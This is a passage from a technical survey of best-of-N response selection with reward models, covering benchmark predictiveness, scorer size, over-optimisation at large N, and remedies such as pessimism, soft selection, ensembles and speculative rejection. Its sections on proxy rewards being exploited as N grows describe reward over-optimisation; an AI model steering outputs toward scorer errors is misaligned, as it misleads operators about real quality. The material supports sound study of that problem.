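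Testing every available scorer in best-of-N is slow, so benchmark developers have checked whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it selects responses. Malik and colleagues did the largest such test with their benchmark, RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had put to chat models. They had Tülu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, factual questions and following instructions, and had 113 reward models choose among the responses. The linear correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result in selection was 0.87. The factuality part of RewardBench 2 was the best single predictor, and the mathematics part predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

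The RMB benchmark covers 49 kinds of request with 3,197 prompts and tests reward models on both pairs and lists of responses. Zhou and colleagues also had reward models choose among five responses, and compared the models' ranking on this task with their ranking on RMB. The correlations were positive but varied with the generator and the test. Accuracy on lists generally predicted selection performance better than accuracy on pairs did, and scores on the older RewardBench predicted it poorly. They left out judge models, so the result applies only to models that output a number.

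*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so that a scorer can't succeed by recognising the stronger model. It reports a correlation of 0.55 between benchmark scores and the quality of models after reinforcement learning, but this is based on only four reward models and is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

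Malik and colleagues publish RM-Bench scores next to best-of-16 results for 17 of their reward models. The correlations below were calculated from those figures and do not appear in the paper. The second column leaves out the three lowest-scoring models, which include models trained on deliberately reversed preferences.

| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the three weakest |
|---|---|---|
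| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |

All three benchmarks reliably identify very bad scorers, which is enough to produce a high correlation. They are less helpful for choosing between decent scorers, which is what an operator usually has to do. With only 14 models left, though, the order of the benchmarks in the last column could easily change in another sample.

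Individual cases show why a reward model with a higher benchmark score can be worse at selecting responses. In the next table, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method. The last column gives the average score of Tülu 3 8B SFT after training with each reward model, compared with 54.1 before training. The two results columns cover different sets of tests, so only figures within a column are comparable.

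| Starting model and data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both mixes | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, both mixes | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Skywork mix | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu mix | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |

Training on the Skywork mix gave a higher benchmark score than training on the Tülu mix, but worse selection. The higher score came from focus and safety, which the seven tests barely measure. The Llama-based reward model was the best at selection but almost useless for PPO. Malik and colleagues found that PPO works much better when the reward model and the model being trained share a lineage. Best-of-N doesn't require this, so an operator can choose a scorer from any model family.

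### Changes in the candidates, the wording and the language

The correlation of 0.87 depends on a fairly weak generator. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5-7B Instruct, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of scorer made less difference. A scorer's performance on one test then no longer predicted its performance on another. Someone who wants to improve a strong generator should therefore test scorers on prompts that the generator sometimes gets wrong.

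Another problem when candidates come from several generators is that the reward model may favour some generators over others. Malik and colleagues found, using responses from eight models to 977 prompts, that reward models ranked responses from the model they were trained from, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. Zhou and colleagues avoided mixing responses from large models in their test because reward models tended to favour one of them.

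Small changes in wording can also raise a wrong answer's score above that of a correct one. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer, which says that the experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, so best-of-3 would have returned it.

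RM-Bench tests how style affects a reward model's ability to pick the correct response. It has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right 89.0% of the time when the correct response had the more elaborate style and 74.7% when the styles matched. When the incorrect response was more elaborate, it was right 46.6% of the time overall and 28.4% in mathematics. Candidates from one generator also differ in length and layout, so this weakness can affect best-of-N selection.

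There is less evidence about changes in wording or language. Malik and colleagues describe two variants of the first RewardBench, one with typos and paraphrases (ReWordBench) and one in several languages (M-RewardBench), but RewardBench 2 doesn't include such tests. Zhou and colleagues kept only English prompts for RMB. In the comparison with implicit rewards, ordinary reward models lost almost nine points when the responses were paraphrases or translations, which suggests that results in English may not hold in other languages. Translated prompts also can't test whether a scorer recognises good advice about local law, religion or manners, so an operator who serves users in another country needs judgments from people who live there.

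### Large scorers and small specialists

Among reward models with the same training recipe, the larger one usually does better on RewardBench 2.

| Recipe | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama | 3B: 74.7 | 8B: 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 | 4B: 75.5 | 8B: 78.4 |
| Malik and colleagues, from Llama Instruct | 8B: 72.8 | 70B: 76.1 |
| Malik and colleagues, from Tülu SFT | 8B: 68.2 | 70B: 72.2 |

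The training recipe often matters more than size. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built from Llama scored well above every 70-billion-parameter reward model in the ranking. In RMB, InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model even beat the 20-billion-parameter one from the same family on lists for both helpfulness (62.6% to 58.5%) and harmlessness (56.3% to 49.9%).

A larger reward model may help more when style is misleading. On RM-Bench, Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model averaged 69.5% accuracy, slightly below Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's 70.1%. But when the incorrect response had the more elaborate style, the larger model was right 56.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the smaller one.

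A small specialised reward model can outperform a larger general model in some areas and do much worse in others. Eurus-RM-7B, trained for difficult reasoning, was right on 67.9% of RMB's helpfulness lists, ahead of GPT-4o as a judge (63.9%) and the 34-billion-parameter Starling reward model (60.4%). On harmlessness, Starling led Eurus by 67.4% to 54.3%. In mathematics, the reward models that Malik and colleagues built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 and their best 70-billion-parameter model scored 69.9, but the mathematics section has 183 prompts, so the difference is about three questions.

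These are all benchmark scores, and fewer studies directly compare reward models of different sizes on selection. In the JETTS tests, the larger Skywork-Critic was better at choosing whole responses, but a small reward model trained on individual steps was better at choosing partial ones.

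## How the number of samples changes quality, and when selection backfires

Most of the selection tests so far used a fixed number of candidates, often 16 or fewer. As N grows, quality may keep rising or eventually fall, depending on which responses the scorer gets wrong.

### What more samples add when the scorer is perfect

Suppose a scorer ranks every response correctly and never gives two responses the same score. It picks the best of N responses, and then the generator writes one more. All N + 1 responses come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best of them. The new response beats the chosen one only if it is the best of all N + 1, so the chosen response wins with probability

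$$P(\text{chosen beats fresh}) = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

This win rate is 75% at N = 3, 94% at N = 16 and 98% at N = 64.

A similar argument explains the formula in the first section for the KL divergence from the generator. Let the rank u of a response be the share of the generator's responses that score below it. A single random response is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of N has a rank below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its rank has density N u^(N−1). Comparing this density with the uniform one gives

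$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 0.43 at N = 3, 1.84 at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64.

The formula is exact only if every response has its own rank. When responses repeat or tie, the true divergence is smaller. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, best-of-2 had a divergence of 0.13, while the formula gives 0.19. The gap can grow without limit as N increases. If the generator already writes the top-scoring answer 20% of the time, then even returning that answer every time gives a divergence of only log 5, or 1.61, and the formula gives a larger value once N reaches 13. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier papers treated the formula as exact, and that later proofs established it as an upper bound.

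### Two ways for a scorer to be wrong

Two hypothetical scorers show how differently errors can behave as N grows. In both cases, the true reward of ordinary responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The first scorer is imprecise about everything. Its proxy reward follows the same kind of bell curve as the true reward, and the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Responses with proxy reward s therefore have an average true reward of 0.5s, however large s is. If m_N is the average of the highest of N draws from the bell curve, the chosen response has an average true reward of 0.5 m_N, which keeps rising with N, but more and more slowly.

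The second scorer ranks 99% of responses perfectly, but the other 1% fool it completely. It scores them above everything else, although their true reward is −3. The chance that at least one of them is among the candidates is 1 − 0.99^N, and whenever one is, the scorer picks it. The average true reward of the chosen response is therefore

$$0.99^N\, m_N - 3\,(1 - 0.99^N)$$

| N | First scorer: win rate against a fresh response | First scorer: average true reward | Second scorer: chance of being fooled | Second scorer: average true reward |
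|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 0.42 | 3% | 0.73 |
| 16 | 74% | 0.88 | 15% | 1.06 |
| 64 | 81% | 1.17 | 47% | −0.19 |
| 256 | 85% | 1.41 | 92% | −2.56 |

The second scorer does best at N = 11, and by N = 64 the responses it selects are worse than a random one. If the bad responses that it scores too highly were ten times rarer, at one in a thousand, the best N would rise to about 70, but quality would still decline after that.

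On random pairs of responses, the first scorer picks the better one 67% of the time and the second 98% of the time. An operator who compared them on pairs would choose the second, which is right for best-of-16 but very bad for best-of-256. Real scorers probably combine both kinds of error, and a benchmark of ordinary pairs barely tests how they score the rare responses that matter most at large N.

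### Where quality fell in experiments

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward of a very large number of responses, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the preference data for training smaller proxy models, and its scores served as the true reward of the responses that the proxies scored highly. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation at every size of proxy model and training set, although larger proxies and more data reduced it, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024).

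Coste and colleagues rebuilt this set-up with open models. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. They also trained proxies on data with 25% of the labels reversed, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. For best-of-N, they generated up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. The KL divergence still reached only about 8.4, because it grows with the logarithm of N.

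Quality can start to fall with far fewer samples than that. Jinnai and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong and quality fell above N = 16. In Jinnai and colleagues' own tests with little training data for the reward model, quality fell above N = 32.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-N on problems with checkable answers, so they needed no gold model. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and drew random subsets to simulate different values of N. When OASST, a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, selected the responses, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as N grew, while the proxy reward kept rising. With Phi-3-Mini as the generator and N = 8,192, selecting with OASST left accuracy 5.6% below that of an unselected response. ArmoRM, the strongest reward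 model on this task, still raised accuracy by 13.1% at the same N.

More recently, *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) measured harmlessness. A 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts from a dataset designed to expose unsafe behaviour, with N up to 256, and a chat model's judgements served as the true reward. Best-of-N with a weak reward model got worse at large N. The weak model never helped much, with plotted scores ranging only from about 0.48 to 0.52, compared with about 0.50 to 0.85 for ArmoRM.

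Over-optimisation therefore does occur, but the N at which it begins varies from a few dozen to more samples than an operator would pay for. Huang and colleagues point out that it may also differ between prompts, so the same N can be too high for some questions and too low for others.

### Whether taking the highest score is the best rule

Huang and colleagues asked what any selection method could achieve with the same generator and scorer. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R, and they describe the problem by two numbers:

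$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{gen}}}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{comp}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{comp}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)}\right]$$

The first is the scorer's mean squared error, the mean squared difference between its proxy reward r̂ and the true reward r* over the generator's own responses. The second, coverage (C), measures how rarely the generator writes the kind of response that a better model, π_comp, would write. If 5% of the generator's responses are correct and π_comp returns only those, each correct response is 20 times as likely under π_comp, so C = 20.

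The shortfall of best-of-N, meaning the average true reward of π_comp minus that of the chosen response, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\, C \log(R/\varepsilon^2)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

provided N is large enough compared with C. The first term falls with N because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as before, since the generator has N attempts to write it. If the scorer's errors fall on exactly the responses that selection favours, the mean squared error among chosen responses can reach Nε², which corresponds to an error of √(Nε²).

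At the best N, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general. The lower limit for any method is proportional to ε. If ε = 0.001, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for an ideal method.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches this limit. It doesn't always return the top response. It gives each candidate a weight

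$$w(y) = \max\left\{0, \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where the operator sets β and the software finds the λ that makes the average weight 1. It then goes through samples and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first that it accepts. Take the four answers about the blue sky from the first section, which scored 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, λ comes out at 0.5 and the weights are 0, 3, 1 and 0. The best explanation is therefore three times as likely to be the final choice as the one that digresses on sunsets, and the other two are never chosen. With β fixed, no response can become more than about R/β times as likely as it was, however large N is, so a rare error can't take over.

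The next table gives each of the two rules' percentage gains in accuracy over unselected responses, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator and N = 8,192. The uncertainty is about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tasks, which are the mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam collection and the harder MATH problems.

| Task and rule | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
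| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest scorer on GSM8K, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 samples instead of choosing the best N. They suspect the gap is small because the answers are simply right or wrong, in which case the theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

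Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute that the theory describes ordinary use (Block is an author of both papers). Doubling all of a scorer's outputs changes its squared error but none of its choices. Developers also train most reward models on comparisons, which don't establish a true numerical reward. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by the win rate against the generator. Their measure of the scorer's error, ε_pw, is the probability that the scorer and the true reward rank two random responses differently. If only the scorer or only the true reward rates the responses as tied, that counts as half a disagreement.

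They also replace C by a quantity that asks how much of π_comp remains out of reach if selection can make each response at most M times as likely:

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{gen}}}\left[\max\left\{0, \frac{\pi_{\text{comp}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)} - M\right\}\right]$$

If 5% of responses are correct, this is 0.05 × (20 − 10) = 0.5 for M = 10 and zero from M = 20. For best-of-N, the shortfall in win rate is at most of the order of

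$$N \varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_{N/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}$$

They prove that no method can guarantee a much smaller shortfall than best-of-N with the right N, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also construct cases in which pessimism has an arbitrarily larger shortfall in win rate than a simpler method they propose.

The two papers are compatible because they measure success differently. The hard cases in the proof by Huang and colleagues involve rare responses with very different true rewards, which can change the average reward a lot but hardly affect the win rate. Win rate is a natural measure when the worst outcome is a dull reply. But a method that returns a slightly better response 95% of the time and dangerous medical advice 5% of the time can have a win rate of 95%. An operator worried about rare, serious failures should therefore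 care more about average reward, or about the failures themselves.

Both theories also describe the worst case for a given average error. The first invented scorer disagrees with the true reward on 33% of pairs and the second on 2%. The bound by Sriraman and Block is therefore far better for the second, even though only the second selects worse answers as N grows. The theories give a reason to be careful with large N, but an operator can't use them to work out which N is too large for a particular scorer.

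Sriraman and Block propose sampling N responses, keeping the N/M with the highest scores and returning one of those at random. With N = 256 and M = 16, this returns one of the top 16. With the second invented scorer, the response would then be bad 16% of the time instead of 92%, and the average true reward would be about 1.2 instead of −2.56. But plain best-of-N with the same scorer already gets 1.11 at N = 11. The method mainly protects an operator who has set N too high, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where this protection isn't needed. They offer proofs but no experiments with language models.

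### Soft selection

Soft best-of-N also leaves the final choice to chance, but every candidate can win. It picks candidate i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r(x, y_j)/\tau}}$$

where τ is a temperature. At τ = 0.2, the four answers about the sky have probabilities of 5%, 63%, 23% and 9%. As τ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and at very high τ it becomes a random choice.

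As N grows, the output distribution of soft selection approaches π*, the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with τ in place of β. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2τ))/N. At τ = 0.2 and N = 256 this bound is 0.14, so soft selection gets close to π* without any training. At τ = 0.1 and the same N, the bound is 21.5, which guarantees almost nothing. Because π* depends on the proxy reward, getting closer to it helps the user only if that proxy is sound.

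Aminian and colleagues analyse what happens when the proxy has errors. They first convert each reward to its rank among the generator's responses, so that only the order matters. Their measure of error is

$$\varepsilon_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{gen}}}\big[e^{\beta (r^*(y) - \hat r(y))^2}\big], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\tau}$$

At β = 0, this error measure is the ordinary mean squared error, and as β grows, it approaches the largest squared error. If the scorer is off by 1 on 1% of responses and exact on the rest, the measure is 0.01 at β = 0, 0.18 at β = 5 and 0.91 at β = 50. The harder the selection, the more the scorer's largest errors matter relative to its average error.

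However, soft selection sometimes returns a response when a better one was available. The bounds limit this loss to at most log C divided by β, where C now measures how rarely the generator writes the very best responses. Aminian and colleagues conclude that hard selection has the better guarantee when the proxy is accurate, while soft selection can have the better one when it isn't. In their experiment, soft selection reduced the decline with the weak reward model. They plot results for several values of β, but an operator would still need some measure of true quality to choose a value.

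### Preferring typical responses

The remedies above change how strongly selection follows the score. Another approach changes the score itself, so that unusual responses need a higher reward to win. The obvious penalty is the KL divergence from the generator. For a single chosen response, this equals minus its log-probability under the generator, so the penalty favours responses that the generator was likely to write. Jinnai and colleagues found that this penalty mostly gave no improvement over plain best-of-N.

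One reason they give is that the penalty varies widely. For one question about Broadway actors, it ranged from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses. The other is that the penalty depends on exact wording, so "I will" and "I'll" count as different texts even though a reader would hardly notice the change.

Their method, MBR-BoN, measures how similar a response is in meaning to the other candidates. It takes its name from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the candidate most similar on average to all the others. MBR-BoN adds this similarity to the reward:

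$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \; r(x, y) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y'} U(y, y')$$

U is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Suppose response A has a reward of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.3, while B has a reward of 0.8 and an average similarity of 0.7. With β = 0.5, A scores 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.05 and B scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.15, so the method selects B.

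Jinnai and colleagues tested this with up to 128 candidates and three proxy reward models whose rankings correlated at only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of a stronger reward model. They report that MBR-BoN beat plain best-of-N in a wide range of settings. They had a development set of 1,000 prompts for each dataset, and an operator without such a set would have to guess β.

MBR-BoN penalises responses that are unlike the others, on the assumption that they are more likely to be scoring errors than rare successes. That assumption fails when most candidates are bad. If a base model refuses a harmful request in only 2% of its samples, MBR-BoN will penalise a refusal because it differs from most of the other samples. It will also penalise the one correct solution to a hard problem.

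Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, explain why such penalties can help. Maximising reward minus a KL penalty gives the same result as preparing for an adversary who may lower the rewards by amounts Δ(y), subject to

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1$$

The adversary can therefore subtract at most β log(1/p) from the score of a response with probability p. With β = 0.1, that is 0.07 for a response the generator writes half the time and 0.46 for one it writes 1% of the time, so a rarer response needs a higher original score to win. The guarantee holds only if the scorer's real errors are within these limits, and it applies to the version of the method that chooses at random according to calculated probabilities, not the version that always returns the top candidate.

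Ichihara and colleagues also tried a much simpler penalty based on length, and it matched or beat the more complicated methods. This suggests much of the over-optimisation in their tests came from a preference for responses of a certain length, which an operator can check for without the mathematics.

### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

If one scorer overrates a response by accident, another might not. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data and combined their scores r₁ to r_k in three ways:

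$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{unc}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, so disagreement counts against a response. The next table gives an invented example with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus half the variance |
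|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.7, 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Overrated by one model | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 2.6 | 0.86 | 0.4 | 0.48 |

The mean picks the overrated response because one extreme score outweighs four low ones. The other two rules pick the sound response.

In the experiments with 44-million-parameter reward models, the worst-case and variance rules showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, even with 25% of the labels reversed. Taking the mean did lead to over-optimisation with this label noise. All three rules ended with a higher gold reward than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Ensembles also improved on single reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the generator.

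These are the largest measured gains among the remedies, but the set-up is favourable. The gold reward model had labelled the training data, so the proxies' errors came from noise and limited capacity. Human preferences may differ from a reward model's output in ways that all five proxies would miss. The five also started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, differing only in the output layer's random initial values and the order of the training examples. If they all learn to reward confident answers, they will all give a confident wrong answer a similarly high score, and the variance will be close to zero.

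A Bayesian reward model estimates this uncertainty with one network instead of several. Training normally settles on one value for each weight. The Bayesian version keeps a range of values that fit the training data about equally well, which gives a range of scores for each response, with mean μ(x, y) and standard deviation σ(x, y). The operator then selects by

$$r_{\text{Bayes}}(x, y) = \mu(x, y) - k\,\sigma(x, y)$$

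where k sets the size of the penalty. If k = 1, a response with a mean of 2.0 and a deviation of 1.5 loses to one with a mean of 1.2 and a deviation of 0.2. A response unlike anything in the training data should have a large σ, which is when caution is most useful. But a bias in the training data shifts the whole range of scores together and leaves σ small, so this method has the same blind spot as an ensemble. Coste and colleagues did not include a Bayesian reward model in their comparison.

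### When the scorer is an untrained chat model

All these best-of-N experiments used trained reward models as scorers. A chat model's likelihood has errors that come from how it is calculated, such as high scores for very short or repetitive text. With more samples, selection is more likely to pick a text that scores well because of these errors.

Suppose a base model ends its response immediately in 1% of samples, and the score is the summed log-probability. Even if the chat model gives that ending a probability of only 1 in 20,000, the empty response has a log-probability of −9.9, which beats −30 for a normal response of 60 tokens. This is the second invented scorer. Best-of-3 would return an empty response 3% of the time, and best-of-64 would do so 47% of the time. If the software discards empty responses, the score favours the next shortest ones. Averaging over tokens removes this problem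 but favours repetitive text. If RM-BoN used three candidates in the tests by Song and colleagues, those tests would hardly have revealed either problem.

Some of the remedies need adapting when the scores are summed log-probabilities. Soft selection at τ = 1 barely softens the choice, because a response at −30 is about 22,000 times as likely to win as one at −40. Pessimism requires scores within a fixed range, which log-probabilities don't have. Converting the scores to ranks, as Aminian and colleagues do, would solve both problems. Choosing at random from the top fraction requires only the order of the candidates, so it works unchanged with any scorer.

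An ensemble of chat models is less promising because models from different developers are likely to assign high probability to the same stock phrases, whether or not the response is good.

Softening also doesn't help if the score is wrong about ordinary responses as well as rare ones. In the first invented model, with a correlation of −0.2 between proxy and true reward, the average true reward is −0.17 at N = 3 and −0.35 at N = 16, so it is best not to select at all. Some implicit rewards agreed with the correct answer on fewer than one in five outside chat comparisons, which suggests that real scores can be wrong in this way.

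When a judge's grades are coarse, extra samples eventually make little difference to quality. If a judge gives its top grade to a quarter of all responses and the software breaks ties at random, then at large N the software returns a random response from that quarter. This is the same as choosing from the top fraction with M = 4. Using the expected grade breaks the ties, which makes larger N more useful but also gives the judge's style and length biases more influence.

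None of the experiments in this section measured how quality changes with N when a chat model's likelihood is the score. Song and colleagues tested RM-BoN at a single, unstated N. The comparison of log-probability with a learned reward on reasoning problems used at most 16 candidates, too few to reliably reveal a problem that affects one response in a hundred.

An operator can measure the curve directly, without a new set of samples for each N. The steps are to generate n responses to each of a few hundred prompts, rank them by the scorer, and have people or a trusted test rate their true quality. If the i-th lowest score belongs to a response with true quality q_i, the average quality of best-of-N is

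$$\sum_{i=N}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{n}{N}}\, q_i$$

The fraction is the probability that response i has the highest score in a random subset of size N. With n = 64 and N = 16, the top-scoring response gets 25% of the weight and the next gets 19%, so most of the rating effort can go to the highest-ranked responses. If the curve drops from N = 16 to N = 64, reading the top-ranked responses will usually show what the scorer is rewarding.

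## What selection costs and how the cost is cut

Best-of-N requires N times as much generation, plus N scoring passes. With a large scorer, these passes can take most of the computation but still finish quickly, because the scorer processes all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

### Counting the work for one answer

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Suppose a generator with 7 billion parameters writes 16 responses of 300 tokens each, or 4,800 tokens in all. Generating them takes 2 × 7 billion × 4,800, or about 67 trillion operations. A scorer with 70 billion parameters then reads the same 4,800 tokens, which takes ten times as many operations.

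Scoring the responses need not take ten times as long as writing them, because a machine writing text must also fetch all of the model's weights from memory for every new token. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that memory access therefore tends to limit speed when a machine writes only a few responses at once, leaving part of its processing power idle. At two bytes per parameter, the generator's weights take up 14 GB, and writing the 16 responses in parallel means fetching those weights 300 times, once per token position. The scorer's weights take up 140 GB, but the machine can read all 16 responses after fetching them once.

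The next table is calculated for a machine that reads 3,000 GB per second from memory and performs 400 trillion operations per second. Whichever takes longer, the reading or the operations, sets the time. The calculation counts only the weights and leaves out the prompt.

| Work | Operations (trillions) | Weights fetched (GB) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B generator writes 16 responses | 67 | 4,200 | 1.4 s |
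| 70B scorer reads them | 672 | 140 | 1.7 s |
| 70B judge also writes 300 tokens about each | 672 more | 42,000 more | 14 s more |
| 70B model writes one response itself | 42 | 42,000 | 14 s |

Scoring takes ten times as many operations as generation but only about 20% more time. A judge that writes out its reasoning loses this advantage because the large model has to generate each assessment token by token. Comparing all pairs of the 16 candidates would take 120 such assessments.

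The last row shows the alternative of letting the large model answer. Best-of-16 with the large scorer uses almost 18 times as many operations, but finishes in about 3 seconds instead of 14. This speed advantage holds only while the machine is lightly loaded. Once it is generating more than about 130 responses at the same time, for this user or others, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the tenfold difference in operations becomes a tenfold difference in time.

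A long prompt can take more computation to process than the responses. If the prompt has 3,000 tokens and the scorer reprocesses it for each candidate, scoring takes eleven times as many operations as in the table. Storing the intermediate results for the prompt avoids nearly all of the extra computation.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use a smaller scorer. In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-32 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia and with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. When Qwen2.5-7B generated the responses, the large scorer gave a 36.0% win rate on AlpacaEval and 55.2% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 35.0% and 55.0% for the small one. The largest difference was on mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter generator, where accuracy was 33.4% with the large scorer and 31.0% with the small one. The two scorers also differ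 in their training, so this doesn't isolate the effect of size. In the example above, an 8-billion-parameter scorer would reduce the total from 739 trillion operations to 144 trillion, a large saving for a loss of a point or two.

### Stopping weak responses early

Speculative rejection, the method of Sun and colleagues, stops weak responses partway instead of finishing all of them. It exploits the fact that a response takes up more memory as it grows, so a machine that can hold 120 finished responses can hold many more beginnings. The procedure is as follows:

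1. Start far more responses than the machine could finish.
2. When memory is nearly full, score every partial response with the reward model.
3. Stop a fixed fraction of them, those with the lowest scores, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining responses are complete, then return the one with the highest final score.

For example, a machine with room for 36,000 response tokens can hold 120 responses of 300 tokens. It starts 1,200 responses and drops half of those remaining each time memory fills.

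| Token positions | Responses in progress | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 1,200 | 36,000 |
| 31–60 | 600 | 18,000 |
| 61–120 | 300 | 18,000 |
| 121–240 | 150 | 18,000 |
| 241–300 | 75 | 4,500 |

The generator produces 94,500 tokens in total, about a quarter of the 360,000 that best-of-1,200 would need. The scorer saves less because it rereads each surviving response from the start at every check, for a total of 166,500 tokens. With the 7B generator and the 70B scorer, the total number of operations is 44% of what best-of-1,200 would need.

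The method assumes that partial scores predict final scores well enough to keep the good responses in the upper half at each check. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a request for help stealing from a bank account. A response that began by refusing scored 2.92 partway and 8.19 when finished, while one that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and −0.50. They also generated 1,000 responses to one prompt and scored them after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens without changing the result. Nobody knows the winner's partial score in advance, so the method instead stops a fixed fraction of the responses at each check.

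The assumption is less likely to hold when quality depends on the ending, as in a calculation. If the best response has a 90% chance of surviving each of the four checks in the example, it survives all of them only 66% of the time, although another good response may remain. Reward models trained on complete responses can also misjudge fragments, as they seem to have done in ARGS. Speculative rejection needs less accurate scores, because the reward model only has to identify the weaker half and the final choice still uses complete responses.

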